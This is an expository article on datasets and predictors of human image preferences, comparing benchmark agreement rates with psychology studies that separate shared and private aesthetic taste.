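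As with PickScore, the researchers adapted CLIP to predict the recorded choices. The resulting predictor, HPS v2, scored 83.3% on the dataset's test set.

Ten people ranked each group of images in the test set. The repository lists only 400 images from each of five older generators, which fits a test of 400 prompts with one image from every generator. If 100 of the groups also included a real photograph, there would be 15,300 pairs, and ten people's answers would make 153,000 choices, the number in the repository. If so, more than half of the generators in the test contributed nothing to the training data. The test was harder because the predictor had to judge unfamiliar kinds of image, but images from older generators are often obviously bad, which made it easier.

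HPS v2 scored 83.3%, five points above the 78.1% listed for "Single Human" in the repository's results table, but this may not mean that it beats people, because the two figures almost certainly measure different things. The 78.1% is the rate at which two people agreed. The 83.3% is almost certainly the model's agreement with the average of all the annotators' rankings, which is the label in the test file. Wu and colleagues added the individual rankings to that file only in August 2023, after they had released the test data.

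The right human figure to compare with HPS v2's accuracy is then 85.0%, the rate at which one person's choices matched the averaged ranking. By this measure, HPS v2 was about as accurate as a typical annotator, or slightly less accurate.

HPS v2 would have matched about 73% of individual people's choices (0.833 × 0.85 plus 0.167 × 0.15) if its disagreements with the averaged ranking were spread evenly over easy and difficult pairs. If they all fell on pairs that divided people equally, it would have matched 85%, since either choice on such a pair agrees with half of people. The true figure is probably in between, because predictors tend to go wrong on close pairs.

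Wu and colleagues also used the test set to choose their training settings. This tends to inflate a score, because the settings that do best on a particular test do so partly by chance. It is unlikely to explain all of HPS v2's advantage, because on a second test set, with images from ten better generators, HPS v2 scored 73.2% and PickScore, the best of the rival predictors, scored 67.8%.

### Why people agree more about some images than others

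The lowest and highest agreement rates in Human Preference Dataset v2 are 61.6% and 93.1%. If people split in the same proportion on every pair from the same two generators, these rates correspond to splits of about 74 to 26 and 96 to 4. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two images' scores would differ by about 1.1 in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

The difference arises mainly because some generators were much better than others. When one image is a blur and the other competently depicts the prompt, nearly everybody prefers the competent one, whatever their taste. When both are competent, people have to choose based on something else, such as colour, mood or style, and they may disagree or not care much.

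Image generators at the time differed widely in quality. When Xu and colleagues compared six of them, people ranked each generator's best image for 100 prompts. CogView 2 won 74 of its comparisons with the other five, while each of the others won at least 340, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 362 and DALL-E 2 with 390. People would probably agree easily when comparing a CogView 2 image with one from DALL-E 2, and disagree much more often when comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion. All three generators contributed images to Human Preference Dataset v2.

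Wu and colleagues collected the rankings for the second test set in a similar way to the original ones, but all the images came from ten of the better generators. The figures in the table are from *HPS v2*.

| | Original test set | Images from ten better generators |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 73.2% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 67.8% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 67.4% |
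| LAION's aesthetics predictor | 76.8% | 57.8% |

Agreement between people fell by nearly 13 points because the bad images, which had made some choices easy, were gone. The drop doesn't show that human taste had become more arbitrary.

LAION's predictor (last row) does not use the prompt, yet on the original test set it came within two points of person-to-person agreement and did better than ImageReward. On the better images it was only eight points above chance, so most of its success on the original set must have come from spotting images that were plainly worse. The other predictors also fell, but they stayed at least 16 points above chance, so they had learned something about how people choose between two good images too.

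An agreement rate therefore depends on the images as much as on the people who judge them. A researcher could make taste look almost universal by including enough failed images, or almost random by pairing images that hardly differ. Image generators have become much better since 2023, so the high agreement in the early datasets is a poor guide to how much people agree about newer images.

### Testing each predictor on the others' data

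A predictor might do well on its own test set by learning the habits of one group of annotators or the quirks of one set of instructions. If it also predicts the choices of people who worked under other conditions, the preferences it has learned must be more widely shared. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for all three predictors on all three test sets. The table below uses those scores, except for PickScore's result on the ImageReward test, which comes from Xu and colleagues.

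| | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | Human Preference Dataset v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% | 62.8% | 79.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| HPS v2 | 63.8% | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| CLIP-H, with no training on preferences | 60.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% |
| LAION's aesthetics predictor | 56.8% | 57.4% | 76.8% |
| Chance | 56.8% | 50% | 50% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Ma and colleagues report 61.6% for PickScore on the ImageReward test, while Xu and colleagues report 62.8%. HPS v2's 63.8% on Pick-a-Pic is comparable to the other figures in that column only if Ma and colleagues handled ties as the original test did.

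The larger differences show that much of what a predictor learns from one group's choices carries over to another's. PickScore learned from unpaid users who judged images of their own ideas without guidelines. It still predicted the choices of Xu and colleagues' trained annotators, who followed written rules, only about two points less often than ImageReward did. On Human Preference Dataset v2, it came within four points of the predictor that Wu and colleagues had trained for that dataset. The second result is weaker evidence by itself, because LAION's predictor also did well on those images. But PickScore and ImageReward each beat LAION's predictor by about ten points on images from better generators, where obvious failures in the images can't explain the result.

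Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. On Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward matched plain CLIP-H and HPS v2 beat it by only three points, while PickScore beat it by nearly ten. Some of what PickScore learned must be specific to Pick-a-Pic's users, prompts or images.

Another result hints that the circumstances of the choice matter. HPS, the predecessor of HPS v2, scored 66.7% on Pick-a-Pic, more than HPS v2 did, although it was trained on only about 25,000 choices. Those choices came from people using an image generator on Stability AI's Discord server. These people resemble Pick-a-Pic's users more than hired annotators do, because they knew what they wanted from the image and nobody had told them which faults to penalise. Kirstain and colleagues caution that the predictors also differ in network size, training settings and the kinds of images they were trained on, and don't try to separate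 these influences.

The three projects therefore measured overlapping but different sets of preferences. Some preferences are shared, so a predictor can learn them from one group and apply them to another, while others depend on who is choosing, for what purpose and under what instructions.

### What the remaining errors could be

Ma and colleagues' predictor, HPSv3, has since surpassed the 2023 scores, reaching 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic and 85.4% on Human Preference Dataset v2. The datasets are still in use. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on both Human Preference Dataset v2 and a later version of Pick-a-Pic, with more than a million examples. It describes Human Preference Dataset v2 as the cleaner source of labels, though not free of bias.

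Later scores show that some of the early errors came from predictors failing to learn preferences that were in the data, so 70.5% was not the point where systematic preference ended and arbitrariness began. Ma and colleagues trained two networks under the same conditions and tested them on Pick-a-Pic. CLIP-H reached 63.9%, while a much larger network, built to process images and language together, reached 70.6% with the ordinary training rule and 72.8% with one that allowed for uncertainty in its scores. The training method also affects accuracy when the network and data stay the same. Kirstain and colleagues obtained only 65.2% when they trained PickScore with a different penalty.

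But better networks are unlikely to remove all the errors. A Pick-a-Pic user who chose the image that PickScore ranked lower may have a lasting preference for muted colours, or may have clicked without much thought.

The designs of the three projects make it hard to tell consistent personal taste from arbitrary choice. None of them reports how often people made the same choice when shown the same images again. Pick-a-Pic identifies its users by anonymous codes, so a researcher could look for consistent tendencies in one person's choices. But each user judged images from their own prompts, and there is usually no second user's opinion of the same pair. ImageReward has only one annotator's ranking for each prompt.

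Human Preference Dataset v2 comes closest to what is needed, at least in its test set. Wu and colleagues wrote that they had not tracked which annotator made which choice, but the test file in *HPS v2* now gives each individual ranking with an anonymous code for the person who made it. If each code always stands for the same person, researchers could check whether someone who disagrees with the majority does so in a similar way across images. A consistent pattern would be evidence of private taste. Finding none would be harder to interpret, because people might have stable preferences about particular images that follow no pattern researchers thought to look for. Researchers would have to show the same people the same images again to tell those preferences from noise.

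## Benchmarks since 2025 and what they leave out

Many images in the 2023 test sets were so bad that the choice was obvious, so newer benchmarks use better images. The 2023 records also didn't show whether a surprising choice came from taste or from carelessness, so most newer benchmarks favour pairs that people agree about. This makes their labels more dependable, but it also removes much of the evidence about how widely people share their preferences.

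### HPSv3 and its uncertain scores

Human Preference Dataset v2 lacked attractive photographs and images from newer generators, such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. To train HPSv3, Ma and colleagues added both, including nearly 58,000 photographs. They also added choices that users of the generator Midjourney had made between images from their own prompts. The new dataset has about 1.17 million comparisons.

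Ma and colleagues selected both annotators and pairs for consensus. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each new pair, and only pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95 were used for training. In one of the paper's examples, eight of nine annotators agreed and the score was 0.98.

Earlier predictors give each image a single number. HPSv3 gives it a mean score, μ, and a spread, σ, and treats the image's score as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread. The probability that people prefer image A is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over all possible draws:

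P(A over B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), where rA comes from N(μA, σA) and rB from N(μB, σB)

If image A's mean score is two points higher and neither score has any spread, A has an 88% chance of being preferred, as in the ordinary model. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2, that chance falls to about 73%. HPSv3 can therefore predict the same preference with less confidence.

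The spread pulls the probability towards 50% but never past it, so it can't change which image HPSv3 favours. On pairs without ties, any gain in accuracy must come from training, where a large spread stops a few odd labels from distorting the means. The gain was 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, which has ties, and less than one point on the other three test sets. The spread also doesn't show why a choice is hard to predict, because differences in taste, wavering and mistakes can all increase it.

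HPSv3 scored 76.9% on its own new test set, 11 points ahead of PickScore, the next best. But it had an advantage, because most of the generators in that test had also produced some of its training images.

Ma and colleagues also traced the source of HPSv3's gains on the older tests by training its network on each of the three older datasets alone and comparing the results with those of the full version.

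| Dataset | 2023 predictor trained on it | HPSv3's network trained on it alone | HPSv3 trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.5% | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| Human Preference Dataset v2 | 83.3% | 82.3% | 85.4% |

Trained on the same data, the much larger network did about as well as the 2023 predictors. This suggests that those predictors had already learned most of what can be learned from their training data. Adding other people's choices to the training data then raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 points. If the groups' preferences had nothing in common, one group's choices would not have helped to predict another's.

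### How Multimodal RewardBench 2 selects its pairs

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, set out to build a harder test. It covers several tasks, including image editing, but only the image-generation part matters here. They built that part in four steps:

1. They took prompts from five existing benchmarks and collected images from eight recent generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. Each pair shows two images for the same prompt, often from the same generator.
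2. Nine multimodal language models (models that process both text and images) judged each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts matched, which in practice means 17 or 18 of them.
3. Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, judged each remaining pair without knowing which generator had made which image. They rated each image's quality and its faithfulness to the prompt, explained their ratings, and then gave an overall preference on a scale.
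4. The researchers dropped pairs if the three preferences were very far apart, if their average was close to the middle of the scale, or if there was no majority for either image.

The last step kept about half of the pairs that people had judged, leaving 1,000 for image generation. The paper doesn't report how many pairs each rule removed, and some may have been cut only to reach a round number. We therefore can't infer that people had no shared preference about the removed pairs.

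Annotators agreed with each other on the remaining pairs 95.3% of the time, ignoring ties. The company that supplied the annotators had also reviewed disagreements and corrected judgments it considered mistaken. Some corrections presumably fixed real errors, such as a miscounted object, but any correction towards the majority also raises the agreement rate.

The table gives some of the scores on image generation. Guessing would earn 50%.

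| | Agreement with the majority of annotators |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| HPS v2 | 54.7% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| CLIPScore, which measures only the match to the prompt | 51.0% |

The first four are general-purpose models that compared the two images according to written instructions. The others score one image at a time.

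*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) later reported 70.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is still below Gemini 3 Pro. More recent models could well do better.

### Why these scores can't be compared with those of 2023

The selection of pairs pushed the two figures in opposite directions, so they don't establish that people agree about images 95% of the time or that the best model is 21 points behind.

Removing easy pairs lowers the models' scores. Suppose a model is right about 98% of easy pairs and 74% of the others. If 40% of the original pairs were easy, it would score about 84% on the full set and 74% after the filtering, even though its ability to predict preferences hadn't changed. The 2023 test sets kept their easy pairs, so a model that scores 74% on this benchmark may be better than one that scores 80% on one of those.

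The filter may also have slightly favoured Gemini 3 Pro, which, unlike GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not one of the nine models used to decide which pairs were easy. The filter kept a pair only if at least two of the 18 verdicts differed from the rest, so the nine models were unusually likely to be wrong on the remaining pairs.

Removing contested pairs raises human agreement. Suppose people split 70/30 over every pair, and researchers keep only the pairs on which three annotators are unanimous, which would be 37% of them (0.7³ + 0.3³). Those three annotators always agree on the remaining pairs, but a fourth person would agree with them only 67% of the time. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* filters less strictly, since it can keep pairs with a two-to-one majority. Still, its 95.3% agreement comes from the same annotators whose agreement helped decide which pairs stayed, so new annotators would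 probably agree with them less often.

Like the fourth person, the models are tested on whether they match a verdict to which they didn't contribute, on pairs selected because three other people mostly agreed. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can predict a known consensus. This is useful for comparing models but provides little evidence of how often people reach a consensus. The contested pairs would provide more, and personalised benchmarks, which record what each individual likes, depend on them.

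Much of the consensus may also have little to do with taste. In one of the published examples, annotators preferred an image by GPT-Image-1 to one by FLUX because the prompt asked for a railway underpass and FLUX had not drawn one. In another, one of two images from the same generator lost because it contained only five people, which didn't match the prompt. A model that fails on such pairs has miscounted or misinterpreted the prompt, and its failure isn't evidence about whether preferences are arbitrary.

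### Why the older predictors fell so far

ImageReward's 54.0% is only just distinguishable from guessing, because the sampling error on 1,000 pairs is about 1.6 points. PickScore's 58.6% is clearly better than guessing. It is only three or four points below its result on the ImageReward test, but far below the 70.5% it reached on Pick-a-Pic and the 79.8% it reached on Human Preference Dataset v2.

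Hu and colleagues suggest that several predictors were trained on images from older generators and became less accurate on images from newer ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because HPSv3 was trained on images from FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 as well as older generators, yet it beat PickScore by only 1.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Models also score lower when the differences between the images are subtler. In 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs, both images come from the same generator, so neither has the advantage of a better generator. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on these pairs and 79.7% on pairs from different generators. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 59.1% and 71.0%, respectively.

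The prompts are more demanding too. Some require several objects in a particular arrangement, legible text, or something the generator must infer from general knowledge. A predictor that mainly recognises attractive images won't detect a misspelled sign. Even so, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the benchmark's prompts as generally simpler than those of real users. The benchmark also can't show whether what users want has changed since 2023.

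The regularities in the 2023 data could be real even though accuracy fell. For example, a predictor might have learned that people dislike a third arm. People still do, but that rule can't help it choose between two images in which everyone has two arms. The filter makes this worse, because the nine models probably removed pairs with such an obvious difference as too easy. PickScore beat CLIPScore by 7.6 points, although it was trained only on Stable Diffusion images and most of the test images came from very different generators. Some of what it learned must therefore be fairly general, but that covers only a small part of what people consider when both images are good.

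The results for HPSv3 and for Gemini 3 Flash, a model with no special training on preferences, show how much the choice of test matters. The Gemini 3 Flash results come from *AutoRubric-T2I*.

| | *Multimodal RewardBench 2* | HPSv3's own test set |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 65.6% |

Each is more than ten points ahead on one of the tests. HPSv3 had an advantage on its own test because it was trained on choices by the annotators whose preferences that test measures. The two groups of annotators also had different tasks. Ma and colleagues told theirs to weigh qualities such as detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only how well the image matched the text. In the two sample records they published, people took an average of six seconds per pair in one and ten in the other. The annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench 2* had to check each image against the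 prompt and write their reasons before choosing. People may choose systematically both from a quick overall impression and after careful inspection, but still favour different images.

### Predicting choices and ranking generators

Developers often want to know which of two image generators people prefer overall, and this is much easier to predict than a single choice. Suppose people prefer generator A's image to generator B's in 60% of pairs, and a predictor matches their choice 60% of the time, whichever image they chose. The predictor will pick A's image in 52% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). This small lead is enough to identify the more popular generator about 90% of the time over 1,000 pairs, and almost always over 10,000 pairs.

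Ma and colleagues compared several predictors' rankings of about ten generators with a human ranking. The table shows the rank correlations alongside the predictors' accuracy on individual choices in HPSv3's test set.

| | Accuracy on single choices | Correlation with people's ranking of generators |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 0.94 |
| HPS v2 | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 0.77 |
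| CLIP | 48.6% | 0.30 |

ImageReward mispredicts more than 40% of individual choices but still ranks the generators in roughly the right order. With so few generators, small differences between the correlations are weak evidence, and a few very weak generators can make a high correlation easy to achieve.

Averaging removes errors only if they don't consistently favour one generator. Ma and colleagues found that an open-source aesthetics predictor strongly preferred images that looked like oil paintings. Such a predictor would overrate any generator with a painterly style, and testing more images would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

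Arena, a website where people vote between the outputs of rival AI models, relies on averaging to rank new models before enough people have voted. For images, it trained a predictor on more than three million choices between two images, made by users who had written their own prompts. Arena reports that on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* this predictor leads all others that score images one at a time by more than nine points, but it doesn't give the absolute score. If the runner-up was HPSv3 with 60.2%, Arena's predictor scored above 69%, which is close to GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro.

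Arena's users were not the benchmark's annotators and chose under different conditions, yet their choices helped to predict the annotators' consensus. This is further evidence that the older predictors' low scores were not due to a limit set by human taste. The newer predictor's advantage could come from more data, newer images, harder prompts or a better network, and Arena doesn't separate their effects.

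Arena also reports a correlation above 0.98 between rankings from predicted and real votes, for models released after April 2026. This figure apparently concerns text, since it comes before the "Beyond text" section of the announcement, which introduces the image predictor and gives no such correlation for it. In the same test, the predicted votes identified the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their real scores differed by over 10 points. If Arena's points follow the usual Elo scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51.4% of votes. A program can detect a difference that small only by averaging many votes, so its success is almost no evidence of how well it predicts any single vote.

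### Street scenes and crops

In all these results, people may have preferred an image because it followed its prompt. Two other kinds of test avoid this problem by using photographs without prompts.

Place Pulse 2.0 contains about 110,000 street-view images from 56 cities. People saw two streets at a time and chose the one that looked, for example, safer, livelier or more beautiful. *UrbanAlign* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to predict these choices without retraining the model. GPT-4o first looked at streets that people had rated high or low and proposed features that might explain the difference, such as greenery and colour coordination for beauty. It then scored both streets in each pair on every feature, and a simple statistical model weighted the features using people's choices on similar pairs.

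The method predicted 70.0% of choices about beauty, compared with 62.9% when GPT-4o simply named the more beautiful street. The greenery score alone identified the preferred street in 64.4% of pairs.

To estimate human agreement, Zhang and colleagues randomly split each pair's voters into two groups and compared the groups' majority choices. For beauty, the groups agreed on 82.9% of pairs, about 13 points above the program's 70.0%. This gap could be due to chance, because the program's figure comes from only 43 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 55.8% to 83.7%.

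The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the program's score leaves out pairs that people called equal. The human figure seems to include them. Its reported kappa of 0.709 implies a chance agreement of only about 41%, whereas two random groups choosing between two answers would agree at least 50% of the time. With ties included, the program scored 66.7%. For safety, it scored 81.8%, almost the same as the human figure of 81.6%, though from only 49 pairs.

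*CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences between different crops of the same photograph. The subject, light and colours are nearly the same in each version, so people are mostly judging composition. Fourteen programs each cropped the same 1,019 photographs. With the original, that made 15 versions and 105 possible pairs per photograph, or 106,995 pairs in all. Twenty graduate students who specialised in aesthetics and composition judged the pairs and could declare ties.

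As in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, language models judged the pairs first, but here their verdicts decided only how many people judged each pair. Two people judged a pair if all five models agreed, and four or six did if the models disagreed. The benchmark therefore keeps both easy and contested pairs, but it still reduces people's answers to a majority label.

The older predictors ImageReward and HPSv3 matched between 55% and 59% of these labels, so they had evidently learned little about framing. CropReward, which Sheng and colleagues trained on other photographs from the same benchmark, matched 76.1% for general scenes and 77.7% for portraits. The annotators' preferences about framing were therefore regular enough for a model to learn. CropReward also matched 82.2% of the choices in a separate cropping dataset without further training, so at least some of what it learned applies beyond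 these 20 students.

It succeeded partly because it received the original photograph alongside each crop. Without the original, accuracy fell to about 71% for both kinds of photograph, probably because a crop alone doesn't show whether something important is missing.

CropReward compared pairs of crops accurately but was poor at finding the single best one. The crop it ranked first of the 15 was also the annotators' favourite for only 30% of general scenes and 32% of portraits, compared with about 7% for a random pick. The best few crops of a photograph are often nearly the same, so a predictor can order most pairs correctly and still put the top few in the wrong order.

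Sheng and colleagues also trained a cropping program to produce crops that CropReward scored highly, then showed people its crops beside those of six other methods. Five people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the new program's crop in 75.7% of 3,000 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on recorded choices, because the program made new crops to suit the predicted preferences and people generally preferred them.

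## Rating the same images twice: shared taste and private taste

Preference benchmarks usually record a person's verdict on an image only once, which mixes stable taste with noise. Psychologists who study beauty separate the two by asking many people to rate the same images in two sessions. They then estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the images, from lasting differences between people, and from noise. The clearest case is abstract art, where people disagreed a great deal and about two thirds of the variation that a single session would have left unexplained was repeatable.

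### How a second session separates taste from noise

The method treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + image + person + (person × image) + error

The image term is how far an image's average rating lies above or below the overall average, and it represents shared taste. The person term is how generously someone rates in general. The person × image term, or interaction, is how much more or less someone likes an image than we would expect from its popularity and that person's generosity. It represents private taste. Error is whatever else changes between sessions.

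Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, gives the example of three faces with average ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7 every time. Her high opinion of the third face is private taste. If she had given it a 7 one week and a 3 the next, we would have no reason to think she liked it more than other people do.

A single session can't distinguish these cases, because the interaction and the error both appear as one unexpected rating. Knowing how well people agree with each other isn't enough either. Hönekopp imagines raters whose ratings correlate at 0.40. If each person's own ratings in two sessions also correlated at 0.40, people would agree with each other as well as with themselves, so everything repeatable in their ratings would be shared, even though 0.40 seems low. For the same reason, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*,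 treat test-retest reliability as an upper bound on the expected agreement between raters.

Hönekopp summarises the result in a single number, the beholder index:

beholder index = interaction / (interaction + image)

Both terms are variances. The index is 0 if all stable taste is shared and 1 if it is all private. The formula doesn't include error, but researchers need the second session to separate error from the interaction.

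Two correlations give nearly the same answer. Let r be the typical correlation between two people's ratings, and R the typical correlation between one person's ratings in two sessions. A correlation ignores generosity, so the person term drops out. If we also ignore small overall shifts between sessions,

r = image / (image + interaction + error)

R = (image + interaction) / (image + interaction + error)

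and the beholder index is 1 − r/R. In Hönekopp's imaginary case it would be 0. If R were 0.80 instead of 0.40, it would be 0.5.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's evidence for stable personal taste could have come from people who mark everything harshly. Leaving out the person term solves this problem, but a harsh rater may really like the images less. Hönekopp found that people who gave higher ratings on average also tended to look at the faces for longer, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. He therefore also reports a second version of the index, which counts the person term as private taste and comes out higher. The version without the person term is more relevant to choices between two images, because a generous rater scores both images higher by the same amount.

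### Abstract art and faces

Leder and colleagues used this design with 95 women, 100 abstract artworks and 100 photographs of men's faces. They had selected both sets, using pilot ratings, to include more and less appealing images. The women first saw every image in a set for two seconds, to get a sense of the range, and then rated each one on a seven-point scale. They repeated the whole procedure a week later. About half of them had instructions to follow their own taste, with these results:

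| Source of variation in ratings | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Person × image (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Person (generosity) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Shifts between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

If people had rated the artworks only once, the interaction could not have been separated from error, and a researcher could have dismissed the combined 69% of the variance as noise.

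A woman's ratings of the artworks in the two sessions correlated at 0.71 on average, close to the 0.80 for faces. But two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2 for artworks, compared with about 0.5 for faces. Taste in abstract art was therefore consistent from one week to the next but mostly not shared. A woman's own rating from the week before was a much better guide to how much she would like a painting than the painting's average rating was.

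The artworks' index is higher both because they differed less in popularity and because the variance due to private taste was about twice as large for artworks as for faces (1.34 and 0.68 on the seven-point scale). Leder and colleagues suggest that abstract paintings invite personal associations. A Jackson Pollock might remind one viewer of an untidy desk and another of an untidy lifestyle. Their experiment didn't test this explanation.

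The other women had to ignore their own taste and estimate what people in general would like. For faces, this group's average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the averages of the women who followed their own taste, so they had an excellent idea of which faces were popular. For artworks the correlation was only 0.64, although the averages within each group were highly reliable. The women evidently had some common notion of what people like in abstract art, but it was a mediocre guide to what the other group liked. (They may also have been thinking of people unlike themselves.)

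The instruction also did little to bring their ratings of art together. The image's share of the variance rose only from 15.9% to 17.9%, error rose from 22.6% to 31.1%, and the interaction still accounted for 38.2%. The women disagreed consistently even about what other people would like. Researchers therefore can't assume that asking annotators to judge general appeal removes stable differences between them.

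The participants were young heterosexual women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, and none was an art expert. The own-taste figures come from only about half of them. Leder and colleagues gave no confidence intervals because they considered the available methods unsuitable, so the exact indices are uncertain. But the result for faces is close to the index of 0.37 that Hönekopp found for women rating men.

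Rating scales alone don't explain private taste, because people can agree closely on a scale when they are judging something visible. In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) had 99 people judge 120 neutral faces. Differences between the faces accounted for about 60% of the reliable variance in judgments of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% in judgments of trustworthiness.

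### How the choice of images changes the result

Hönekopp wanted to correct a common claim that people largely share their standards of facial beauty. Researchers had based this claim on the high reliability of average ratings, but the Spearman-Brown formula shows that averages can be reliable even when individuals agree little. In his three experiments, people rated faces twice, a week apart.

| Faces | Raters | Beholder index |
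|---|---|---|
| 77 white faces | 31 white adults in Germany | 0.49 |
| 60 Asian, Black and white faces | 31 Asian, Black and white adults | 0.56 |
| 54 white faces | 100 German students | 0.44 |

Shared and private taste were therefore about equally important. At least one person ranked the most popular face in the second experiment first, but someone else ranked it 30th out of 60.

Hönekopp then divided each set of faces in two. One half contained the faces with middling average ratings, and the other contained the most and least attractive faces. These are the averages across the three experiments:

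| | Variance from shared taste | Variance from private taste | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of similar attractiveness | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Faces of very different attractiveness | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

When the faces were similarly attractive, the variance due to shared taste fell by about nine tenths, because people had little left to agree about, while the variance due to private taste hardly changed. The beholder index therefore depends on which images a researcher includes, as agreement rates in benchmarks do. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* calls it a common finding that individual differences explain at least half of the variance in aesthetic judgment, but no such figure can hold for every set of images.

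This makes it harder to compare kinds of image, though some differences recur. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, found a high proportion of shared taste for faces and natural landscapes, but strong individual differences for artworks and for building interiors and exteriors. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed with each other more about the landscapes, but each person's own judgments were equally consistent for both, so carelessness can't explain why they disagreed more about buildings.

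The pattern doesn't depend on rating scales either. *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), an announcement of these results, reports that people also had to press keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen. Agreement was again highest for faces, followed by landscapes, and very low for art and architecture. The announcement overstates this result when it says that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. That would require opposite tastes, whereas low agreement means only that one person's favourite is a poor guide to another's.

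Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because these matter in everyday life. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes an earlier experiment by Vessel and Rubin (2010), in which people compared pairs of images. Each person's choices were consistent, but people agreed with each other much more about real-world images than about abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin offered a different explanation, that people agree when they have the same associations with the things depicted.

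Data from Bignardi, Smit and colleagues' *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (2024) fit the second explanation slightly better. Participants agreed even more about scenes than about faces, and the scenes included construction sites and classrooms, which are human artefacts with a familiar meaning. But the scenes may also have varied more in attractiveness, which alone would raise agreement.

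Films show a similar contrast. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* used visual features to predict how beautiful viewers found two films from moment to moment. Models trained on some viewers' ratings also predicted those of other viewers, but less well for *Loving Vincent*, a film made from paintings, than for the nature film *Home*.

### Everyday photographs

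OASIS is a set of 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), 757 people in the United States each rated the beauty of 225 of them. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, while two individuals' ratings correlated at only 0.40 on average.

To separate private taste from noise, Brielmann and Pelli had another 59 people rate 45 of the photographs twice. They concluded that shared taste accounts for 19% of the variance in beauty ratings and private taste for 58%. These figures make taste look more private than it was, because Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations. Once differences in how generously people rate are set aside, the unsquared correlation between two people's ratings gives the shared fraction of the remaining variance, so shared taste should account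 for about 40% of it. In support of this, they also found that a photograph's average rating explained 36% of the variance in individual ratings.

Ratings from the same 59 people have a mean squared retest correlation of 0.77, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88. The beholder index is then roughly 1 − 0.40/0.88, or 0.55. By this measure, taste in everyday photographs is about half shared and half private, as Hönekopp found for faces.

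Even 0.55 may be slightly too high, because people gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, and anyone who remembered an earlier answer would have seemed more consistent. With a retest correlation of 0.75, typical of the studies with a week between sessions, the index would be 0.47.

A preference also counts as stable in this design if it lasts the week between sessions, even if it would fade within a year. Bignardi and colleagues suspect that people's preferences among particular images are partly a passing state. They expect that, over long periods, agreement between two people about such images will be less repeatable than how typical each person's taste is. They saw early signs of this in a further sample but call for more research.

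### Where private taste comes from

Private taste could come from genes, from upbringing or from experiences that even siblings don't share. Comparing identical and non-identical twins helps separate these influences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds normally grow up together in one family.

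Germine, Wilmer and colleagues (2015) tested the face preferences of more than 35,000 online volunteers and then studied twins, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). Medical News Today reported that two people picked at random agreed only 48% about faces, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency. This figure likely refers to the shared part of their stable ratings, which would match Hönekopp's estimate of about half. It can't be the share of pairs on which they preferred the same face, since random choices would give 50%. The researchers concluded that individual differences in face preferences come mostly from experiences specific to each person.

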